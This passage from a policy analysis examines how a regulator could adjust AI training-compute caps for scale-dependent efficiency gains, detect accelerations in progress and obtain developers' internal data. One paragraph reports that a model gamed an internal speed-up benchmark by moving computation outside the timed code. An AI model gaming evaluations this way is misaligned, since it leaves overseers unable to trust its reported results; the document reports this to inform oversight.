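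The researchers then compared Transformers with the LSTM, the earlier standard design, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both at a range of sizes, and the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the original runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the revision, these gains are 7.9 times and 29 times. In both versions, using 30 times as much compute made the advantage about four times as large.

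### Why the gain grows with compute

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A / C^a

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and a are constants, and a larger a means that loss falls faster as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line whose slope is set by a. The revised fits give a = 0.093 for the modern Transformer and a = 0.067 for the LSTM.

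To find the gain, suppose that the new method uses compute C, and ask how much the old method needs for the same loss:

A(old) / C(old)^a(old) = A(new) / C^a(new)

Solving for C(old) and dividing by C gives the gain as a power of compute:

G(C) = K × C^s, where s = a(new) / a(old) − 1

K is a constant that depends on the two fits. If the slopes are equal, s is zero and the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. For the LSTM and the Transformer, s is 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or 2.4.

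Gundlach and colleagues also tested a "Retro" Transformer with the four older parts. Its value of a was 0.089, so s is only about 0.045, and they treat the gain from the newer parts as nearly independent of scale. That is reasonable for explaining history, but over eight orders of magnitude an s of 0.045 still multiplies the gain by 2.3, which is more than the factor of two that a cap can tolerate.

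Some gains don't follow a power law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling gives 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost no gain at 10¹⁹, 7× at 10²³ and 46× at 10²⁵. Researchers who tested the new rule only between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen its advantage nearly disappear, and could easily have concluded that it was useless at scale.

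### Reconstructing eleven years of progress

To estimate total progress, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and combined them with published estimates for methods they had not tested. At ICML, they reported a total gain of 6,930× relative to the LSTM. They attributed close to 90% of it to scale-dependent changes, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. Those changes were worth about 2,700× and everything else about 2.6×, and the logarithm of 2,700 is 89% of the logarithm of 6,930.

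The revision lowers the total to 3,360× and the scale-dependent share to 88%. Over eleven years, the new total averages about 2.1× a year, compared with 2.2× before the revision and 2.8× in the 2024 study. The reconstruction now falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small untested innovations might account for the difference.

The two scale-dependent changes are the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla scaling. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from developers using more compute with these two older ones.

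### What this means for a cap

The simplest adjustment rule divides the original cap by the efficiency gain. If the gain depends on compute, the regulator has to use its value at the new cap, so the rule becomes

cap(t) × G(cap(t)) = cap(0)

When G(C) = K × C^s, the solution is

cap(t) = (cap(0) / K)^(1 / (1 + s))

Suppose s is 0.1 and tests at 10²⁰ FLOP show that new methods are three times as efficient as those from the reference date. The table compares the correct adjustment with the result of simply dividing the cap by three.

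| Original cap | Gain at the new cap | Correct new cap | Cap after dividing by 3 | Too loose by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.7× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 5.1× | 2.0 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7× |

The same methods improve efficiency 7.7× at the higher cap and 5.1× at the lower one. If the regulator applied the larger figure to the lower cap, that cap would be 1.5 times too tight. The regulator therefore has to measure near the cap, which means measuring at lower compute each time the cap falls.

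The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers, all built by the same method but with more compute each year. In the original analysis, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer from the same period. The law should name the best methods known on the reference date as its baseline, because an already obsolete baseline would credit developers with progress made before the cap existed. It should also require that the code and data needed to run those methods be preserved.

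A cap would also stop the growth in compute that produced some of the past gains in efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the original figures to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without that growth. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would last longer than the usual estimate of 3× a year implies, which weakens the case for also restricting research on algorithms.

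That conclusion is plausible, but the 155× figure is a poor guide to the rate of progress under a cap. Nearly all of the gain comes from one invention, the Transformer, and Forethought measured it at a millionth of the compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would allow. A comparable invention would improve efficiency far more at the cap. Progress under a fixed cap might be slow for years and then jump when somebody finds a method that scales better.

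### How far the results can be trusted

The largest objection is that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and points out that the degree of scale-dependence might change with scale, as it does for Chinchilla scaling.

Small errors in the slopes produce very large errors over that distance. In the revision, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical error in each exponent is only about 0.001, but they expect most of the uncertainty to come from other sources, particularly the training settings.

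Training settings can greatly affect the result. Following an older recipe, they first trained the LSTM with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Turning it off lowered the loss of one small model from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling up would take about eight times the compute, which equals the whole gain they measured from LSTM to Transformer at the smallest scale. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so other settings might also narrow the gap. Any comparison of this kind can favour the newer method because far more people have spent time tuning it.

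The experiments also varied only the training method, not the data. Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier work for the effect of data, including a comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested that effect directly. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

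At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain over the six years and better model recipes gave 3.7×, which multiply to 44×. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Multiplying the separate gains overstated the total, as it did for the parts of the Transformer.

Patel and Han estimate a combined rate between 1.49× and 1.65× a year, but this range covers only one standard deviation. They expect the real uncertainty about model recipes to be larger because they did limited tuning. The benchmarks were also noisy. One newer recipe, NeoX, scored worse on them than GPT-2's recipe at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on held-out text.

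It is also unclear how gains from data change with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is better not to filter at all. A small-scale test could therefore underestimate gains from architecture and overestimate gains from data.

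Neither experiment covers post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is likely scale-dependent, since training can reward a model only when it succeeds, and small models often fail completely. But nobody has published a function relating compute to the gain from post-training, like the one Gundlach and colleagues published for pre-training.

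### Three readings of the evidence

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) takes the results as evidence that the core learning algorithm has improved very little. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer context windows and reinforcement learning separately, and agrees that they matter. He says he has no experience training language models.

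As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold fall might come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), software that uses the chips better (2.5×) and better data (8×). Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, so for a compute cap his breakdown implies a 40× reduction over seven years, or about 1.7× a year, though he offers the individual factors only as an example.

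Readers objected that Gundlach and colleagues had left out too much. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments didn't test, including Muon, an update rule that the reader estimated improves efficiency by about 2×. Gundlach replied that these techniques were important but that the study had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. The low figure may therefore be fair for that period but a poor forecast of progress in 2027.

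Ho gives the experiment a lot of weight but still guesses that efficiency grows 10× a year. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for two models with fairly similar algorithms. He thinks scale-dependence explains part of the discrepancy and better data explains more. He argues that scale-dependence can't explain all of it, because models improved a great deal in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

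*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses efficiency rates to model how far AI can speed up AI research. It takes pre-training rates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale from the work of Gundlach and colleagues. Compounded over two years, the gains at those rates differ by a factor of 2.8.

Cunningham and colleagues' model normally treats a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of compute, as does the concept of effective compute. They acknowledge that this equivalence fails when efficiency gains depend on scale. In that case, studies that vary only compute can't show how much capability better algorithms add. They keep the assumption in their calculations because they have no better alternative, and ask AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales, which a regulator also needs.

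### Could a regulator run a standing test?

Public contests already do something similar on a small scale. Since May 2024, participants in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the shortest time. A reader of Byrnes's essay posted an analysis of the records by the AI model Gemini, which found that the improvements shrank after about the twelfth record. The reader added that the records had come at very uneven intervals.

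The speedrun scores entries by time, which falls when software uses the chips better, even if the number of operations stays the same. In 2024, one entry gained 9% just by updating PyTorch, the software library it ran on. A regulator would have to score entries by FLOP instead, and would also need larger models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations that look good at small scale don't look good at large scale.

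A contest does help with badly tuned baselines, because many people have an incentive to improve the same code. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) took advantage of this when it tested whether an extra stage of training before ordinary text is worth its compute. It started from nanochat's default settings, which users had already tuned well, then searched for the best model size at each compute budget so that a poorly chosen size wouldn't hurt either method.

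After the cap falls, the reference runs may exceed it. Showing that a new method at 10²⁴ FLOP matches the old one at 10²⁵ requires training the old one at 10²⁵, which is above the new cap. The regulator could solve this by training the reference recipe once, before the cap first falls, at a series of sizes up to the original cap, and keeping the results. Each later update would then need only runs of the new method at or below the current cap.

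The cost is modest for a government. Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight V100s, an old data-centre chip, for three days. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000 and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million. A thousand H100 chips would take about 12 days for the smaller run and four months for the larger, based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures for the chip. Tuning adds about 40% more compute if it follows Gundlach and colleagues, who tried eight learning rates at each size, each on 5% of the training data.

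An update might therefore take two months once the reference runs exist. If efficiency grows 10× a year, a two-month delay makes the cap 1.5× too loose, which is within the allowance of 2× but leaves little room for other errors. Testers could use less compute by stopping at 1% of the cap and extrapolating the rest. If the estimate of s is wrong by 0.05, extrapolating adds an error of 1.3× over those two orders of magnitude and would add 1.8× over five.

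The regulator would still have to decide what counts as equal performance. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a set of reusable baselines, each with about a billion parameters, for comparing model designs. Every pre-training run in its comparison of recipes finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best task scores. A 1% difference in loss can also matter, because at a loss of 3.0 on Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer curve it is equivalent to about a third more compute.

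The hardest requirement is knowing which methods to test. A released model shows how well a complete recipe works, but its developer may not have published the whole recipe or tested which parts helped. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines whether the technical reports of 40 open-weight models give evidence for the components their developers present as new. Outsiders often have even less information about proprietary models. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense benchmark with roughly a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thought better training data might explain the result, but outsiders couldn't rerun the training to find out.

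A standing test of public methods would therefore give only a lower limit on the efficiency gain. A cap based on it alone would be too loose, because it would miss the gains from leading companies' private methods and data. The test is most useful for measuring s, which can be estimated only very poorly from released models. The regulator needs s to convert an efficiency estimate made at one scale into an estimate at the cap.

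## Noticing a change in the rate before the cap is out of date

Between measurements, a regulator can keep lowering the cap at an assumed rate, which works while the true rate stays close to it. If developers start improving their methods much faster, the cap will be too loose until somebody notices the change, decides it is real and gets a new cap into force.

### From a discovery to a new cap

After a researcher finds a better training method, a developer has to use it in a large training run and release the resulting model before outsiders can test it. Analysts then have to decide whether the test results depart from the trend, and officials have to change the cap.

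| Stage | Quick case (months) | Slow case (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From discovery to a large training run | 1 | 6 | Assumed |
| Training | 2 | 4 | Assumed |
| Post-training, safety tests and internal use | 1 | 3 | Assumed |
| Public evaluation | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Statistical detection | 2 | 5 | Simulation by Ho and colleagues; prediction intervals from Epoch AI |
| Official decision | 2 | 6 | Assumed |
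| Entry into force | 3 | 6 | EU AI Act |
| Total | 11.5 | 31 | |

The last stage follows the EU's procedure for delegated acts. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object after the Commission notifies them, and either can extend this by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the change can take effect sooner. The Commission must consult experts from the member states during the decision stage, before it adopts the act.

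The first stage does no harm, because a method that nobody has used in a large run hasn't made any large model more capable. The process takes 10.5 months from the start of the training run in the quick case and 25 months in the slow one. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the delay formula, g^L, implies that a cap adjusted only after each measurement would be 7.5 times too loose in the quick case and about 120 times too loose in the slow one.

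A cap that already falls at 10× a year avoids that error for as long as the rate holds. If the pace of progress doubles, so that two years' improvement happens in one, the halving time drops from 3.6 months to 1.8 and efficiency grows 100× a year. The cap then falls behind by a factor of ten each year, and builds up the same errors of 7.5 or 120 times before it is corrected.

The two official stages account for about half of the delay. A law could remove most of that half by fixing the formula in advance and letting each new measurement change the cap automatically.

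### Testing an alarm on simulated data

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested whether the method behind the ECI could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities rise steadily until the start of 2027 and then rise twice as fast, while benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 models released over ten years, and each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks.

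The detector uses only benchmark scores. It estimates each model's capability, keeps the models that were the best of their time, and fits two straight lines that meet at the date that best fits the data. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, the detector reports an acceleration.

With moderate noise in the data, the detector found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

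The detector also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it signalled one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The paper calls the method ad hoc and recommends using it only to flag cases for further investigation. It doesn't report how often the detector missed a real acceleration. If the threshold is 2×, random error alone would push the estimate for a true doubling below the threshold about half the time.

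A further problem for a cap is that the detector tracks capability, which also rises when developers use more compute. By the paper's figures, the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods contributed about 0.30. Suppose the pace of efficiency growth doubled, from 6× a year to 36×, while compute kept growing as before. The contribution from methods would rise to 0.60 and the total to 0.85, an acceleration of only 1.5×. A detector with a threshold of 2× would probably miss this. Efficiency would have to grow about 150× a year to double the growth in capability.

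An indexed cap offers a simpler test. If the cap falls exactly as fast as methods improve, the best models trained under it shouldn't get better. Since doubling the compute adds roughly three ECI points, a rise of three points among those models would mean that the cap was about twice as high as it should be. The regulator would have to exclude models from before the cap and any that learned from them. The measurement is also barely precise enough, because Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

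### What an alarm is worth

Whether to believe an alarm depends on how common real accelerations are. Assume that in any given period there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and that the detector catches 90% of real accelerations. Both numbers are guesses. In 1,000 such periods there would be 100 real accelerations, and the detector would find 90 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 38% of the other 900 periods, which is 342. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

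90 / (90 + 342) = 21%

An alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, so about four in five alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 10% to under 2%. An alarm would be right 42% of the time at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations (14%) and 16% of the time at the highest (54%).

A second alarm would raise the probability from 21% to 38%, but only if it were independent of the first. Running the detector again a month later wouldn't provide an independent alarm, because the data would be nearly the same. A test comparing old and new methods at equal compute would be closer to independent, because it uses different models and is subject to different errors.

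Other evidence can also change the probability a regulator starts with. If the regulator already put the chance of an acceleration at 50%, the same alarm would raise it to 70%.

### How long it took to notice the last change

When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real data, it placed a break in spring 2024. The frontier advanced by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. That is an acceleration of 1.95×, just under the detector's threshold of 2×, so it would not have reported the change.

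Epoch AI later repeated the exercise with ECI scores up to December 2025 and got a similar result, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to 15. The best estimate for the date of the break was 8 April 2024, but the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3× to 3.1×. Only 17 of the 149 models analysed had been the best of their time. The Bayes factor was 5.7, meaning that the data were 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who initially gave a break a 10% probability would raise that to only 39%, even with data extending more than a year and a half past the estimated date.

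The clearest study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which examined four measures of capability: the ECI, a mathematics index, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the test.

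Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit the data best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on any one measure, so the study couldn't give a precise growth rate. The exception was WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers may have directed little of their new reinforcement learning at such tasks. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

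OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, 19 months before the study. If the pace of efficiency growth had doubled then, from one order of magnitude a year to two, a cap still falling 10× a year would have been 38 times too loose when the study came out. Epoch AI's study was retrospective, and a regulator who ran the test every month could have suspected a change much earlier. But the early signs were weak. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the existing trend would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

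The most recent scores are just as hard to interpret. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September according to Epoch AI, was almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174. By mid-November the trend had reached 168, with a 90% prediction interval extending up to 174.

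A score that high would occur about one time in twenty if nothing had changed. Epoch changed its statistical method in early November, so part of the jump may come from the new scale. But according to Globaia, METR had estimated that same month that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. A regulator using the ECI alone would have to wait for the next few releases to tell whether the rate had changed.

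### Testing each release as it comes

Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for evidence that arrives a piece at a time. The classic example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For each new result, the tester calculates how many times more probable it is if the rate has changed than if it hasn't, and multiplies these ratios together. To catch 90% of real changes with 5% false alarms, the tester signals a change when the product reaches about 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. If the product falls low enough, the tester accepts that the rate hasn't changed.

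Epoch's 13 leading reasoning models appeared 53 days apart on average, and their scores scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points. Suppose the growth rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year immediately after a release. The next leading model would be about two points above the old trend, a result about five times more probable under the new rate than under the old one. The model after that would be about four points above the old trend, which is hundreds of times more probable under the new rate. The product of these two ratios would pass 18 at the second release, three and a half months after the change.

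This is a best case because it assumes the tester knows the old trend exactly, knows when the change might have happened and has accurate scores. Epoch AI's prediction intervals allow for errors in the trend and the scores. If growth had doubled on 9 June 2026, the last date in the fitted trend, a typical leading model would have taken about five months to rise above the top of the interval, which is the slow case in the table of stages.

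Since nobody knows in advance when the rate will change, a regulator would probably use a variant called CUSUM. This method also accumulates evidence, but resets to zero whenever the total favours the old trend. The regulator sets the threshold of evidence for raising an alarm. A lower threshold detects real changes sooner but produces more false alarms, so the law could state how many years should normally pass between false alarms, and the threshold could be calculated from that.

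The regulator also has to decide what to do while the evidence is still weak. If an alarm has a 21% chance of being right, acting on it makes sense when missing a real acceleration would be at least 3.8 times as harmful as tightening the cap unnecessarily, because 79 / 21 = 3.8. If the regulator must choose between lowering the cap by 10× a year and by 100× a year for the next three months, the wrong choice would leave the cap too high or too low by a factor of 1.8 by the end. A cap that is too low delays training runs until the regulator raises it, but the regulator can't undo the training of a model that a high cap allowed.

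This favours a temporary reduction in the cap that begins with the alarm and expires unless further evidence confirms it. But with so many false alarms, developers would face frequent interruptions and lose trust in a regulator who was usually wrong. A reasonable first response could be to measure more often, which puts little burden on developers.

### Why automated research leaves less time

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If they come to do most of it, the regulator will have much less time to react. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that progress that would take many years at the current rate could happen within months. At 10× a year, five years of progress is a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. If that took six months, the halving time would be about 11 days, and even the quickest process described above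 would be too slow.

A smaller acceleration is also a problem when it happens between reviews. Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP falls continuously by a factor of 10 each year, and is reviewed every twelve months using evidence that is six months old. Six months after the start, AI systems double the pace of research, and efficiency begins to grow 100× a year.

| Months since the start | True efficiency gain | Correct cap | Cap in force | Too loose by |
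|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2× | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| 9 | 10× | 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8× |
| 12 (first review) | 32× | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 3.2× |
| 18 | 320× | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10× |
| 24 (second review) | 3,200× | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 10²³ | 32× |

At the first review the cap is 3.2 times too high, but the evidence stops at month 6, just before the change. The reviewers find that efficiency has grown exactly as the law assumed, so they keep the same rate for another year. If the evidence had been three months old, they would have seen a tenfold gain where they expected 5.6×. They could then have corrected the cap for the difference and suspected that the rate had changed. Fresher evidence would have helped more than a better estimate of the old rate, because the existing estimate was already exact.

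Automated research also makes the trend in released models a poorer guide. Anthropic points out in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that the improvement measured up to Mythos reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building it. Mythos's own contribution shows up only in later models. A company can also use a new model in its own research for weeks or months before releasing it, and might never release it, so several rounds of improvement could take place before outsiders have anything to test.

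There are reasons to expect a slower acceleration. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic also says that promising ideas have to be tested at scale, which takes compute as well as researchers. Even if both arguments are right, the rate could still double, which would be enough to make a yearly review too slow.

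A regulator could also slow the feedback directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They expect companies would then usually release models before using them in research, which would give evaluators time to test each one first. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as AI research, and the rule would slow useful work such as safety research unless the law made exceptions.

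### Signs that might come earlier

Evidence from inside companies could shorten the wait. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a small program for training a language model, which is closely related to what a regulator wants to know. The Mythos system card reports average speed-ups of 17× for Claude Opus 4.5, 34× for Opus 4.6 and 52× for Mythos. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve 4×.

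But the test measures running time on one small task, so it doesn't show how many FLOP would be saved in a large training run. It is also open to cheating. In some attempts, Mythos moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded the attempts it identified as invalid and had people check the best results.

Anthropic also tests for acceleration with its own version of the ECI. Progress up to Mythos was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the breakpoint. A threshold of 2× would have triggered an alarm for some choices and not others. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely, and the company's scores can't be compared directly with those in the public index. Its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend, but because it was less capable than Mythos, its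 score couldn't show whether the frontier had slowed again.

Anthropic attributed the faster progress to discoveries its human researchers made without much help from AI. A discovery loosens the current cap by the same amount whether humans or AI made it, but the source matters for the forecast. A single human discovery may raise efficiency once without changing the rate of progress, while AI assistance could keep increasing that rate.

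Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quick but unreliable. Technical staff at Anthropic reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive on average as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this would less than double the overall speed of progress, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much benefit. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey in it gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

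Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. But research also involves choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting results. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined what happens if such work is a strict bottleneck. If it takes up half of a researcher's time and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding would only double the pace of research.

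Revenue is public or nearly public, but it is less directly related to training. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in the first part of 2026. The total can accelerate like this even if no company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic about 10×, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

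Even first-hand reports of breakthroughs need checking. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear how much credit the model deserved.

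## Obtaining evidence on gains that developers do not publish

A company that finds a better training method knows roughly how much compute the method saves long before outsiders can test a model trained with it. A regulator with the same information could adjust the cap much sooner, but companies have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most useful evidence is in developers' own experiments. Developers try new methods in small training runs before committing to a large one, so they measure the compute savings directly. Runs at several sizes would also show whether a saving grows with scale, which is very hard to tell from released models. Anthropic has sometimes called these savings "compute multipliers" (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

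Companies also keep their training recipes private, including the data mixture and the details of the model's design. Without the recipe, nobody else can train a model the same way and compare it with one trained by an older method at equal compute. Companies usually keep even the total training compute secret. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models gave an upper limit on compute for most of them but did not give the actual amount for any.

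Public data also leave out unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it. An outsider who dates a gain by the model's release therefore dates it too late.

The figures that companies do publish tend to measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. Neither lines of code nor engineers' productivity measures how many FLOP a training run saves.

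Developers have an obvious commercial reason for secrecy. A company that can match its rivals' models with a third of the compute can train a better model on the same budget, but it loses that advantage if rivals learn its methods. Anthropic gives the related reason that publication could help other developers go faster. A regulator should take this seriously, because if a company publishes a method that cuts compute threefold, every developer can use it and the cap has to fall to a third of its level for everyone.

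That argument is much stronger for methods than for measurements. A rival who learns only that somebody has achieved a threefold saving may look harder for it, but still has to work out the method. Under a cap, companies would also have a motive to hide their gains to keep the cap high.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The fullest test of inside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

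*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. But it did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports.

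Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was very uncertain, and a figure closer to 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

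Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4×. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including the unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration only slightly. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had put it at about 1.7×. The extra models mattered more for the shape of the trend, because they make it much harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. With public models alone, someone could still argue this.

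### Compute, AI assistance and a rival explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established this without Anthropic's compute figures. The remaining likely causes are better methods, better data, and anything that raises benchmark scores without making a model more capable in general.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the AI share, and METR calls its own estimate substantially uncertain.

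In informal polls on Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that such a large number could be compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, she reasons, finding better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Her calculation relies on a very simple model of research.

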